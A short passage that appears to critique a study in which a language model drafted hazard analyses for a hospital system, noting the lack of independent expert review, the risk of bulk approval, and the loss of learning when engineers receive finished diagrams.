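The largest gap is that no safety engineers independently assessed the same analyses. The researchers acknowledge this and say a qualified reviewer must stay involved, but they did not test how well one would review 183 fluent entries, many of them correct. The hospital has already seen what can happen when a person approves an agent's work in bulk, and could plant a few faulty entries here too, to check whether the reviewer catches them.

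People may also learn less if a model drafts the analysis. Holthaus describes software teams that changed how they thought about design after building control structures and discovering missing feedback. An engineer who receives a finished diagram might not have that experience. The hospital's own team could analyze the system first, then use the model as a second analyst. The engineers and pharmacists could then check whether anything that appears only on the model's list could really happen.
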